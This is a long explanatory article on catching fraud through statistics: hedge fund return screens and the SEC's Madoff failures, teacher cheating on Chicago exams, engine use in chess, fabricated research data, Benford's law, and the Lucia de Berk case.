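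Another flag is a low correlation with known strategies. Researchers have built "style factors", which are sets of returns that mimic common hedge fund strategies. If a fund really uses one of these strategies, its returns should correlate at least partly with a style factor, but someone inventing returns has no particular reason to make them match one.

Bollen and Pool also looked for smoothing, which tends to make each month's return resemble the one before, a pattern called serial correlation. If a manager spreads a large gain over two months, the fund reports two moderate gains in a row. Some managers may smooth only their losses, because they want investors to see gains immediately. Serial correlation then appears mainly after bad months, which is a separate flag.

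Bollen and Krepely had designed an early version of this flag and tested it on simulated funds that delayed their losses. It caught 80% of them with ten years of monthly returns, but only 33% with three. It flagged about 5% of real funds, which they considered consistent with the small number of reported frauds. But a test at the conventional 5% significance level would flag that many honest funds by chance, so the figure alone is not evidence of fraud. The flag appeared most often in funds where investors moved a lot of money in and out, which is more telling because those managers had the most to fear from reporting a loss.

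The remaining flags are signs that a person may have made up the numbers. A fund may have very few losing months, too many returns of exactly zero, or the same return again and again. Some last digits may also appear too often. In honest returns, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits.

Bollen and Pool used statistical theory and simulation to set the point beyond which each flag marks a record as suspicious, as Bilney (2013) explains in a digest published under the same title. For instance, a fund triggers the flag for too few losses if an honest fund would have less than a 10% chance of producing the number of losses reported.

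For example, if a fund's monthly returns follow a bell curve with an average of 1% and a volatility of 2%, about 31% of months will be negative, or 18 or 19 out of 60. The chance of 13 or fewer losing months is roughly 8%, and the chance of 14 or fewer is roughly 13%, so the fund triggers the flag if it reports 13 or fewer.

The cutoff for flagging repeated returns has to depend on a fund's volatility. Among 60 returns rounded to the nearest hundredth of a per cent, a fund with a volatility of 2% will have two or three matching pairs on average by chance. A fund with a volatility of 0.5% will have about ten, because its returns fall in a narrower range. A single cutoff would therefore wrongly flag low-volatility funds as suspicious.

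Using many flags increases the chance of a false alarm. If ten flags each had a 10% chance of going off for an honest fund, independently of one another, about 65% of honest funds would trigger at least one. Bollen and Pool therefore also combined the flags into a single risk score, so that a fund stands out only if its record looks odd in several ways.

### How many flags would be right

Bollen and Pool tested the flags on 8,770 funds that had reported returns between 1994 and 2008. According to Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters*, 195 of these were "problem" funds, which had faced SEC enforcement or investor lawsuits. Some of the 195 had committed trading violations such as insider dealing, which don't necessarily involve false returns, so Bollen and Pool separated them from the funds with reporting violations.

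*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) reports that the correlation flag went off for 51% of the funds with reporting violations and 23% of the funds with no known problem, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. The combined score did better, with a ratio of about 5, because almost half of the funds with reporting violations scored above the 90th percentile of the other funds, compared with 10% of the others by definition.

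Problem funds made up about 2.2% of the total. If all 195 had behaved like the funds with reporting violations, the results would have been as follows:

| Screen | Problem funds flagged | Other funds flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation flag | 99 | 1,972 | about 1 in 21 |
| Combined score above the 90th percentile | 98 | 858 | about 1 in 10 |

A regulator who treated the combined score as proof of fraud would be wrong about nine times out of ten, but the score would still greatly reduce the number of funds to inspect. To find half of the problem funds, the regulator would have to inspect about 960 funds using the score, compared with nearly 4,400, or about half of all the funds, if they were chosen at random.

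The calculation almost certainly overstates how many of the 195 the score would catch, because a fund guilty of insider dealing may report its returns honestly. If half of the 195 were funds of that kind and scored no higher than ordinary funds, the score would flag about 58 problem funds instead of 98, and about one flag in 16 would be correct.

The one-in-ten figure may also be wrong in the other direction, because some of the 8,575 may be undetected frauds. If 2% of them were, and they scored like the known offenders, about 86 of the 858 apparent false positives would be correct, and roughly one flag in five would be right. Nobody knows how many frauds are undetected, so the one-in-ten figure is only a rough guide.

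Some of the 195 may also have gotten into trouble because their returns looked odd and made an investor suspicious. If so, the flags would perform better in this test than against frauds that hide more carefully.

Bilney raises the worry that dishonest managers will learn the flags and avoid them, but expects many of the flags to stay useful because they follow from what managers want. This argument is most convincing for the flag on too few losing months. A manager can easily vary the last digits of invented returns, but can avoid this flag only by reporting more losses, which drives investors away.

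### Smooth or unusual returns from honest funds

Even a perfectly calculated flag may be detecting something real but innocent. The best-studied case is smoothing. In a 2004 model that Bollen and Krepely build on, Getmansky, Lo and Makarov treat a fund's reported return as a weighted average of its recent true returns:

reported return = θ₀ × this month's return + θ₁ × last month's return + …

The weights add up to 1, so every gain or loss is eventually reported in full and the average return doesn't change, but volatility falls. If both weights are one-half and the true returns are independent from month to month, volatility falls by about 29%, which raises the Sharpe ratio by about 41%. The reported returns also have a serial correlation of 0.5, although the true returns have none.

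A dishonest manager could choose such weights deliberately, but an honest manager's estimates for rarely traded assets produce the same pattern because they rely partly on old prices. The equation describes both managers, so the reported returns alone can't show which one is dishonest.

An investigator can learn more by checking what the fund owns. Bollen and Krepely found significant positive serial correlation in almost 40% of the funds that invested in distressed companies or emerging markets, where many assets are hard to sell. They generally found none in funds that held the most liquid assets. Smooth returns are therefore weak evidence of fabrication in a fund that holds distressed loans, and much stronger evidence in one that claims, as Madoff did, to hold shares in large American companies.

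The flag for losses reported later than gains is meant to avoid this problem, since old prices should delay gains and losses alike. Bollen and Krepely found almost no such pattern in mutual funds or hedge fund indices. Even so, they warn against treating their screen as a test for fraud and recommend it only for choosing which funds to examine.

A low correlation with known strategies is even more ambiguous, because investors pay hedge funds high fees partly to get returns they can't find elsewhere. Vanderbilt University acknowledges that a fund with this flag may simply be delivering the unique returns it promised. There is evidence that some funds do. Hedge funds whose returns depended little on common market factors have tended to do better the following year than those whose returns depended on them heavily. The advantage seems to come from finding investments unrelated to the market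 rather than from timing the market.

By contrast, Bollen later found that the funds with the most unusual returns carried higher risks and were the most likely to collapse, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt expert*. These findings are compatible, since a group of funds with unusual returns could easily include talented managers, managers taking risks that the usual factors don't capture, and frauds. Investors who avoided every fund with a low correlation would also miss many of the managers they most want to hire.

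### What screening found in practice

The SEC began its own screening, called the Aberrational Performance Inquiry, after Madoff's arrest. In March 2011 its head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, told Congress that the agency was looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%, according to Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct*. The SEC later explained that it had no fixed threshold and also looked for returns that stayed steady when markets didn't. A fixed 3% threshold would have missed Madoff, whose main feeder fund beat the index by only about one percentage point a year.

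That December the SEC (2011) announced fraud charges against three advisory firms and six individuals. A year later Bruce Karpati, who ran the unit responsible, said in a speech, *Enforcement Priorities in the Alternative Space* (Karpati, 2012), that analyzing the returns of thousands of advisers had led to seven enforcement actions.

The screen evidently led investigators to several kinds of misconduct, including some it could not have detected directly. One manager charged in 2011 had allegedly worked with brokers to inflate the fund's valuations, the kind of misconduct a screen for odd returns might be expected to find. Another had allegedly abandoned the fund's stated strategy and hidden an investment in a company he chaired.

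The screen had led to only seven of the more than 100 cases the SEC had brought against hedge fund managers since 2010. Karpati did not say how many managers the screen had flagged, and without that figure nobody can work out how often its flags were right.

The seventh case, against Yorkville Advisors, also turned out badly for the SEC. The SEC (2012) charged Yorkville, a New Jersey firm that had managed $1 billion, with overvaluing its investments to hide losses and collecting at least $10 million in excess fees. Karpati said at the time that the SEC's analytics had put the firm "front and center on our radar screen".

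Yorkville mostly lent money to very small or struggling companies, in return for securities that hardly ever traded. In Daniels (2018), *Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Yorkville Advisors, LLC*, the judge described valuing them as "more of an art rather than a science". The SEC's case concerned 15 of the fund's 265 positions, and those 15 made up a third of its assets. But Yorkville's valuation committee had met every month and written down 66 positions, including six of the 15. The auditors had approved the accounts for both years and stood by their opinions after the SEC showed them information they hadn't seen.

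Judge Daniels rejected the claims that Yorkville had fraudulently overvalued the 15 positions. He let the SEC continue only with narrower claims about a statement on the firm's cash and its description of how it had used an outside valuation firm. Seven weeks later, he approved the parties' agreement to drop those claims too, according to the SEC's *Parties Stipulate to Dismiss Remaining Claims Following Partial Grant of Summary Judgment* (2018).

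The ruling shows only that the SEC lacked the evidence to prove fraud, not that Yorkville's valuations were right. Still, screens are least reliable for funds like this one, whose managers had to estimate most of their prices. The investigation began in August 2009, so the SEC and Yorkville spent almost nine years on the matter. False positives do little harm if an inspector can clear a fund in an afternoon by telephoning its bank, but they do far more when the dispute is about what an untraded loan was worth.

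Suspicious returns can give warning years before a scandal breaks. AIJ Investment Advisors, a Japanese company, claimed to have made 241% for its investors since 2002, and in 2009 an industry newsletter called its returns "unnaturally stable". About three years later the company was at the centre of a scandal, and Vanderbilt University reports that some people were calling it "the Japanese Bernard Madoff". The newsletter was right about AIJ, but to judge its method, one would also need to know how many honest funds had equally stable returns.

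## Detecting cheats in exams, chess and research from their results

Exams and chess games give an investigator much more data than a fund's monthly returns do, because they consist of many separate questions or moves. The investigator can estimate how likely an honest performer was to get each one right. A class with an ordinary average score may still have a pattern of answers that honest classes almost never produce.

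### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Chicago's public schools tested their pupils every year with the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. From 1996, schools where too few pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and weak pupils in some grades had to repeat the year. A teacher could avoid both by changing wrong answers on the answer sheets after the test. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for signs of this in pupils' answers from 1993 to 2000.

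They combined two signals. One was a jump in scores that later reversed. Altered answers teach a pupil nothing, so the gain should disappear when the pupil takes next year's test, whereas some of the gain from good teaching should last. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its gain and calculated:

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

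A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71 out of 2. If its pupils had made an average gain in the second year, it would have scored 1.15.

The other signal was an improbable pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, based on the pupil's background and other test scores. They looked for four things: blocks of identical answers to consecutive questions, answers that were too similar across the whole test, a few questions on which the class agreed far more than on the rest, and pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong. It is much stranger for fifteen pupils in a weak class to give the same correct answers to the last five questions than for the ten brightest pupils in a class to get the first five right, because the first questions are usually easy.

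Jacob and Levitt had no list of known cheats, so they estimated the number from how often the two signals, odd answers and a score jump that later reversed, occurred together. In most of the data, classes with odder answers were only slightly more likely to have such a jump. Among the classes with the oddest answers, the jumps were much more common. They used the weak relationship in the ordinary classes to predict how many of the extreme classes would have such jumps without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year.

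This method estimates a base rate without first catching anyone, which the hedge fund screens could not do. It assumes the relationship between the signals would stay weak at the extremes if nobody cheated. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the excess vanished, so the arithmetic alone does not create it. But shuffling also removes any honest effect of sharing a teacher.

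Other evidence makes cheating the most likely explanation. After 1996 the estimated rate of cheating rose in low-scoring classes, which had the most to fear from the new rules, but not in other classes. Classes that mixed two grades, where a cheat would have had to handle two different tests, were 65% less likely to be flagged.

Jacob and Levitt also altered real answer sheets to test their method. When a crude cheat corrected six answers for half the class, the method caught the cheating a little over half the time. It raised a flag only 2% of the time when an excellent teacher produced the same gain honestly, a likelihood ratio of more than 25. They assumed that good teaching mostly helps pupils with the easiest questions they had been getting wrong. The method caught only 4% of cases when a cheat corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

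### Chess players who consult a computer

Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one will tend to choose its moves too often. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the statistical test that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses to detect this. According to *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025), a player rated 1400 should match the engine's first choice on about 39% of moves, a player rated 2100 on about 50%, and a player rated 2800, among the best in the world, on about 61%.

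The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

If a player rated 2100 makes 300 moves, we would expect about 150 to match the engine's choice. If each move independently had a 50% chance of matching, the standard deviation would be √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.7. A player with 180 matches would then have a z-score of about 3.5.

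The coin-flip version can make honest players look like cheats, because some positions have only one sensible move and any competent player will find it. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because his moves in one game matched an engine's more than 80% of the time. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were forced. Without them, Kramnik's match rate was normal.

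Regan therefore uses two tests. A quick screening test compares players with broad averages for their rating and helps arbiters decide whom to watch. The full test takes hours per game. It uses the player's rating to estimate how likely they were to choose each legal move in each position, then adds up those probabilities to get the expected number of matches. Regan says the full test most often gives a lower score than the screening test, because the player had faced unusually clear-cut positions.

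FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating if a player's z-score exceeds 5.00 in face-to-face chess, which would happen in about one in 3.5 million honest performances. The player must then prove their innocence. The threshold has to be this strict partly because so many people play. Regan counts almost 100,000 player performances a year in FIDE events with prizes. A threshold of 4.00, which *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* says an honest player would exceed about once in 31,574 performances, would incriminate about three honest players a year. A threshold of 5.00 would incriminate about one every 35 years, if the model is accurate for such extreme results.

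Cheating is also rare in face-to-face chess, where Regan puts it at one player in 5,000 to 10,000. Online it is closer to one in 50, so the z-score threshold there is only 4.25. When investigators have other evidence, such as a hidden phone, FIDE lets them use a z-score of 2.50 or more as supporting evidence. FIDE treats a complaint as unfounded if it is based only on someone playing better than their rating.

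Kramnik later became an accuser himself, questioning a run in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) object that Kramnik considered only how improbable the streak was, as people did with the nurse Jane Bolding. They estimate a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated, though this depends on the prior probability they took from another former champion, Viswanathan Anand.

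In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The commission objected to his publicly linking named players with cheating before a proper investigation had verified his suspicions. It did not rule on whether his statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it.

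### Research data that varied too little

People who invent data often know what the average should be but forget how much real data vary. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, described two such cases in *Just Post It* (2013). One involved experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna on whether being physically higher up makes people kinder. The averages differed a lot between the groups, as the theory predicted, but the standard deviations were almost identical.

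That is odd because standard deviations measured in small groups vary by chance. In an experiment with three groups of 15 people, each with a true standard deviation of 25, each measured value would typically miss the true one by about 5. All three measured values would fall within one point of each other in only about one in 80 such experiments. The chance of this happening in three out of three separate experiments is about one in half a million.

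Besides making this calculation, Simonsohn checked whether similar studies by other researchers showed the same pattern, and he asked for the raw data, which can rule out innocent causes such as a misprint or an unusual scale. In his other case, the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters had supposedly asked people how much they would pay for a T-shirt. People mostly answer such questions in multiples of five dollars, but the answers in Smeesters's data did not cluster at those multiples. Sanna and Smeesters both resigned in 2012, although Smeesters denied inventing data.

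The anaesthetist John Carlisle applied a related idea to medical trials. If doctors assign patients to groups at random, the groups' average ages and weights should differ by about as much as expected by chance. His method helped expose Yoshitaka Fujii, who had fabricated well over 100 papers. But in 2017 it flagged a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose organizers then discovered that some sites had not randomized patients individually, which was a real fault but not fraud. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version.

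### Benford's law and how to evade it

Auditors look for invented figures using Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data:

share of numbers starting with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many data sets, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and under 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If a company's sales grow at a steady percentage rate, they spend much longer starting with a 1 than with a 9, because they have to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. The law works best for data that range over several orders of magnitude, and it fails for data with a narrow range, such as adult heights.

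Auditors can use the usual tests to check whether data deviate from Benford's law, but not to measure by how much. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) simulated data in which some figures didn't follow the law. With 100 figures, the average test result was not significant even when a quarter of them didn't follow it. With 10,000, it was significant when only 5% didn't. A large company with a few harmless oddities could therefore fail the test while a small fraudulent one passes.

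A fraudster who knows Benford's law can also imitate it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) considers traders who falsify customs declarations by choosing first digits that follow the law and the remaining digits some other way. A first-digit test is useless against them. Even one of the best existing tests of the whole number, set to flag 1% of honest traders, caught only 2% to 8% of simulated manipulators with 500 declarations each.

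Barabesi and colleagues therefore test the later digits, which the law also covers, such as the 742 in 3,742. In simulations, their tests were much better at catching this kind of manipulation. They also tried the tests on traders whom investigators in an EU country already suspected. The traders' first digits fitted the law, but the new tests marked the traders as highly suspicious. That result does not prove guilt. Now that the tests are public, a careful fraudster could generate numbers whose digits all follow the law.

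### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a nurse at a children's hospital in The Hague, to life in prison for murdering four patients and trying to murder three others. An expert had testified that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many deaths and resuscitations was 1 in 342 million. An appeal court upheld the life sentence in 2004 and found her guilty of seven murders. It said it had not relied on the probability.

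She had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts on her ward, and all eight incidents there had happened during those shifts. If incidents fall randomly among shifts, the probability of this is about one in nine million. The expert multiplied it by 27 because 27 nurses might have come under suspicion. He then multiplied the result by the probabilities for two wards at another hospital where she had worked, about 1.4% and 7%.

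Multiplying the probabilities was a mistake. It would make a nurse with an average record on every ward, with a probability of 50% each time, look like a one-in-a-million case after 20 wards. The standard method for combining such results gives de Berk a probability of about one in 1.6 million, more than 200 times the figure the court heard.

The data were a worse problem, because nobody had defined an incident in advance. The hospital searched its records after it began to suspect her, and her presence influenced which events it counted as suspicious. The ward had seven deaths in the three years before she arrived and six in the three years she worked there. The calculation also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to be on duty during an incident, although nurses work different shifts and care for different patients. The statisticians Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom corrected the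 data, allowed for these differences, and got a probability of about one in 25.

Other experts disputed the evidence that de Berk had poisoned a baby. The Dutch supreme court reopened the case in 2008, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

Accusers in chess make the same mistake when they search a game for a run of moves that match an engine's, or count a move as a match if the engine favoured it at any point in its analysis. Regan avoids this by fixing the rules in advance. His screening test runs the engine the same way for everyone and by default counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

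### Retests and hard questions

Fixed rules do not protect against an innocent explanation that nobody has thought of. A retest is often better, because the performer repeats the task under conditions that prevent the suspected cheating. A pupil can take another version of an exam, although a fund manager cannot trade through 1998 again.

Chicago's school system retested some classes in the spring of 2002 and let Jacob and Levitt help choose them. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes how specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table shows the results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

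| Classes | Number | Reading gain over the year | Change on reading retest | Maths gain over the year | Change on maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| No large gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
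| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison groups help rule out innocent explanations for the suspect classes' lower retest scores. Pupils knew that the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test anyway. But the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, and the classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains. In maths, those classes had originally gained almost as much as the main suspects, so nobody could have distinguished the two groups by their averages alone.

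On the retest, scores fell by more than a year's progress in 29 classes. The school system investigated those classes, partly by looking for erasures on the answer sheets. It eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. A drop on a retest is strong evidence that the first score was inflated, but it does not show who inflated it.

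The retest also showed which of the four answer patterns was most useful. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than the others. Identical blocks of answers, which look the most incriminating, predicted a drop of only 3 or 4 points. Jacob and Levitt warn that these estimates come mostly from classes with extreme answers and may not hold for ordinary ones.

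The same comparison can help in chess, because a z-score depends only on the total number of matches. Suppose a player faces 20 easy positions, where we expect a match 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, where we expect one 20% of the time. We then expect 20 matches in total. A cheat who uses an engine for some of the hard positions and deliberately misplays some easy ones might match 10 of each, which keeps the total at 20 and the z-score at zero. Yet an honest player would match 10 or more of the hard positions and 10 or fewer of the easy ones only about once in 150,000 tries.

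Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, built a test that checks whether a player's accuracy rises when positions become difficult. In simulations it caught 98% of blatant cheats, including some whose average match rates looked normal. But the simulated cheats behaved exactly as the test assumed, and real ones may not. The test also caught hardly any cheats who used only a little help, which is a serious gap because a few well-timed engine moves can have a disproportionate effect on who wins (*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, 2026).

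## Why investors and regulators did not act on the warning signs

Chicago's school system retested its suspect classes within a month. Madoff confessed more than 16 years after the first complaint to the SEC, although the SEC had the power to check his trades throughout.

Days after the confession, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general, David Kotz, to find out why the SEC had not acted on the warning signs. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. Their report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (OIG-509, 2009), concluded that the SEC had received more than enough detailed information to justify a thorough investigation, which could have exposed the scheme at any time after June 1992.

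### Six complaints and five inquiries

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) lists six substantive complaints. The first, in 1992, concerned an unregistered company that offered "100%" safe investments to special customers and placed all their money with Madoff. Markopolos sent the second, in versions dated 2000, 2001 and 2005. A hedge fund manager sent another in May 2003. In April 2004, SEC staff inspecting another firm found internal emails in which its employees doubted that Madoff was trading as he claimed.

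An anonymous investor complained to the SEC about Madoff in October 2005, after withdrawing more than $5 million. In December 2006, a "concerned citizen" accused Madoff of mixing a dead client's fortune with money his firm controlled. The same person wrote again in March 2008 to say that Madoff kept two sets of records.

The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations, which are inspections of a firm's business and records. The table combines the two 1992 inquiries.

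| Inquiry | What staff looked for | Evidence from outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | A Ponzi scheme run by an associate of Madoff | Clearing records, but supplied by Madoff | The associate's customers got their money back |
| Washington examination, 2004 | Front-running | None: staff drafted a request but never sent it | Staff moved to another project |
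| New York examination, 2005 | Front-running and favouritism between accounts | A bank reported no recent transactions | Staff ruled out front-running and closed the case |
| Enforcement investigation, from 2006 | Failure to register, poor disclosure to investors | An industry regulator reported no options on one date | Madoff registered as an investment adviser |

In 1992 the SEC treated the repayment of the associate's customers as a good outcome. But repayment could not rule out a Ponzi scheme, which repays some clients with money from others, and nobody asked whether Madoff had taken the money from his other clients.

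The Washington examination began more than six months after the hedge fund manager's complaint, when a separate tip alleged front-running. The manager had not mentioned front-running, but the office that took the case specialised in it. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the examiners' plan left out most of the manager's questions, including whether the options trades were real. The plan did not change after an SEC official discussed those questions with the manager by telephone in January 2004.

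The examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator, for data on Madoff's trades, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to read. At a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz pointed out that there would have been very little data, because Madoff wasn't making the trades.

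The SEC's New York office had meanwhile started its own examination because of the emails found in 2004. The SEC had a database for recording examinations, but the Washington team had not entered theirs and the New York team had not checked it. The New York examiners learned about the Washington examination from Madoff in May 2005.

Madoff's answers to the New York examiners kept changing. He said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, but the examiners had obtained trade confirmations for Fairfield Sentry that showed options trades in 2005.

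Madoff said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. The New York office asked Barclays about any trading for his feeder funds. Barclays replied that Madoff had recently opened an account but that there were no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company, but nobody contacted the affiliate. The examiners later testified that their superior never showed them the reply.

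In June 2005 an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running. This should have made a Ponzi scheme seem more likely, because it ruled out the main illegal way the profits could have been real. Instead the office closed the examination, and the supervisor later admitted they never found out how Madoff made his returns.

### How the SEC handled Markopolos

Markopolos had one strong ally inside the SEC, Ed Manion, a former trader and fund manager who worked in its Boston office. Manion arranged for him to meet the region's head of enforcement in May 2000, but Markopolos says the official understood none of the analysis. Markopolos sent a longer version in 2001, after Manion became convinced that the first had been lost. The New York office did not contact him about either version.

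By 2005 the complaint had impressed the Boston office, which wanted an investigation. Boston sent it to New York because Madoff was there, and because offices had a reputation for hoarding cases. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress its importance, and a few weeks later Boston checked that somebody had taken it on. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that Boston would probably have uncovered the scheme if it had kept the case.

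The New York enforcement staff distrusted Markopolos. One branch chief took an "instant dislike" to him and would not pick up the thick file on Madoff that he offered, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The staff discounted his complaint partly because he was not an insider and partly because he had mentioned a reward. But he could have claimed a reward only if Madoff was front-running, which he had called unlikely, and not if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which he had called "highly likely".

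The investigation focused mainly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his feeder funds had told their investors enough. When the staff questioned him in May 2006, he attributed his timing to a gut feel for the market, and they accepted this. Benefits Canada reports that he also gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, where they could have checked his holdings, but nobody did. Madoff later admitted that he had thought it was "game over" after testifying, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

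The investigators asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. The NASD said no, and the investigators did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades, but decided not to send it.

### The missing call to the clearing house

When two American brokers trade shares, a clearing house records the trade, and its sister company, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), records the shares each broker holds. Madoff kept custody of his clients' investments himself, so any American shares he bought for them in the United States should have appeared in his firm's DTC account. He could not change DTC's records, even though he could print whatever he liked on his clients' statements.

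The inspector general hired FTI Consulting to compare Madoff's claimed holdings with DTC's records, which the examiners had not done. Madoff's paperwork for Fairfield Sentry implied that the fund owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed that Madoff's whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one for every 400 he claimed. Most of those shares probably belonged to his brokerage business.

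The consultants found a similar mismatch in trading volumes. They checked the statements of two funds run by another feeder, Kingate, for 14 stocks on four days in March 2005. In every stock on every day, the two funds had supposedly traded at least twice as many shares as Madoff's whole firm had reported to the NASD. On 14 March they had supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares of Oracle, but the firm had reported about 136,850. The firm's figure should have been larger, because it also included trades for brokerage customers.

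Neither luck nor skill could explain the missing shares, any more than they could explain the option tickets that matched no recorded trade.

The check had some gaps, however. Madoff told the examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and neither set of records would have included those trades. The explanation was implausible, since few American shares trade in Europe at that hour, but an examiner would have had to investigate it. Madoff also claimed to put whole portfolios into Treasury bills on some days, and he could have held those at a foreign institution. An examiner who happened to pick one of those days would have found no shares missing.

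Kotz agreed with a senator that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. The consultants were more careful in the review by the SEC Office of Inspector General, writing that the mismatch, "with further inquiry, would likely have led to discovery of the Ponzi scheme". Their wording seems right, but an examiner who had found one share for every 400 would have known what to ask next.

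In 1992 the SEC did look at the Depository Trust Company's records, but it got them from Madoff. He could have altered them first, so they were not an independent check.

### Inexperience, deference and divided responsibility

Kotz found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had protected Madoff, though many people assumed someone had. One SEC official who had worked on Madoff's case later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz found no sign that their relationship had influenced the examinations. He also found no evidence that senior officials had interfered. Markopolos, who had good reason to suspect wrongdoing, told the senators that he had never seen criminal conduct by SEC staff.

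The evidence for inexperience is very strong. Kotz told the senators that none of the enforcement investigators had worked on a Ponzi scheme, and that the SEC's enforcement lawyers had been generalists. The examination teams of 2004 and 2005 had no one with significant experience of verifying investment returns, and did not understand how Madoff's trades settled. But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because several people had the right idea and then dropped it, and sending a letter that had already been drafted would have taken no expertise.

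The SEC's incentives help explain why its examiners dropped the Madoff case. Inspector General David Kotz said that managers put too much emphasis on the number of examinations completed each year. When examiners at Madoff's office wanted to continue, their supervisor told them time was up. In 2005 the New York examiners also wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff. Closing a case completed a task, so examiners had no obvious reason to risk a great deal of trouble by asking more questions.

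Some critics put more weight on deference. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Senator Charles Grassley accused the SEC of "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite". Madoff certainly tried to exploit his reputation. He spent hours a day with junior examiners, dropped famous names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman. When they asked for documents he didn't want to provide, he became aggressive.

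The staff denied that they had feared for their careers, and Kotz thought that some enforcement lawyers would have liked to bring a case against somebody like Madoff. These denials are weak evidence, since few people would admit to being intimidated. The staff's treatment of Madoff and Markopolos is better evidence. They accepted contradictory answers from Madoff but held a passing reference to a reward against Markopolos. This fits Kotz's view that many of them could not believe that Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme. They may have trusted him too readily without fearing him.

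Responsibility was also badly divided. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, and the enforcement staff did not consult the agency's international office about his supposed European trades. Nobody combined the complaints. Several relied on the same smooth returns, but two also drew on new kinds of evidence. The hedge fund manager had asked brokers about Madoff's options, and the firm whose emails the SEC found had analysed the prices at which he claimed to trade shares.

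Senator Charles Schumer argued that the SEC also needed more money. Kotz agreed that a staff shortage had contributed, for example by leaving junior examiners without a branch chief to supervise them. But the SEC had spent years on Madoff, and he doubted that more people would have helped if they had done the same things.

### Why investors stayed

Feeder funds had the most to gain from trusting Madoff. Hedge fund managers normally charge performance fees, but Madoff said he took only brokerage commissions. The feeders raised the money, dealt with the investors and kept the performance fees, according to the 2001 trade article about his returns that was attached to the hedge fund manager's complaint (SEC, 2003). The article puts the returns of one feeder, Fairfield Sentry, at slightly more than 1.5% a month before fees, or nearly 20% a year, and at about 15% a year after fees. If the feeder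 kept the whole difference, it would have earned more than $40 million a year for every $1 billion it passed to Madoff.

A feeder that reported its doubts and withdrew would have lost that income at once. The feeders therefore had a clear motive not to look too closely, but this does not show what any of them knew or suspected.

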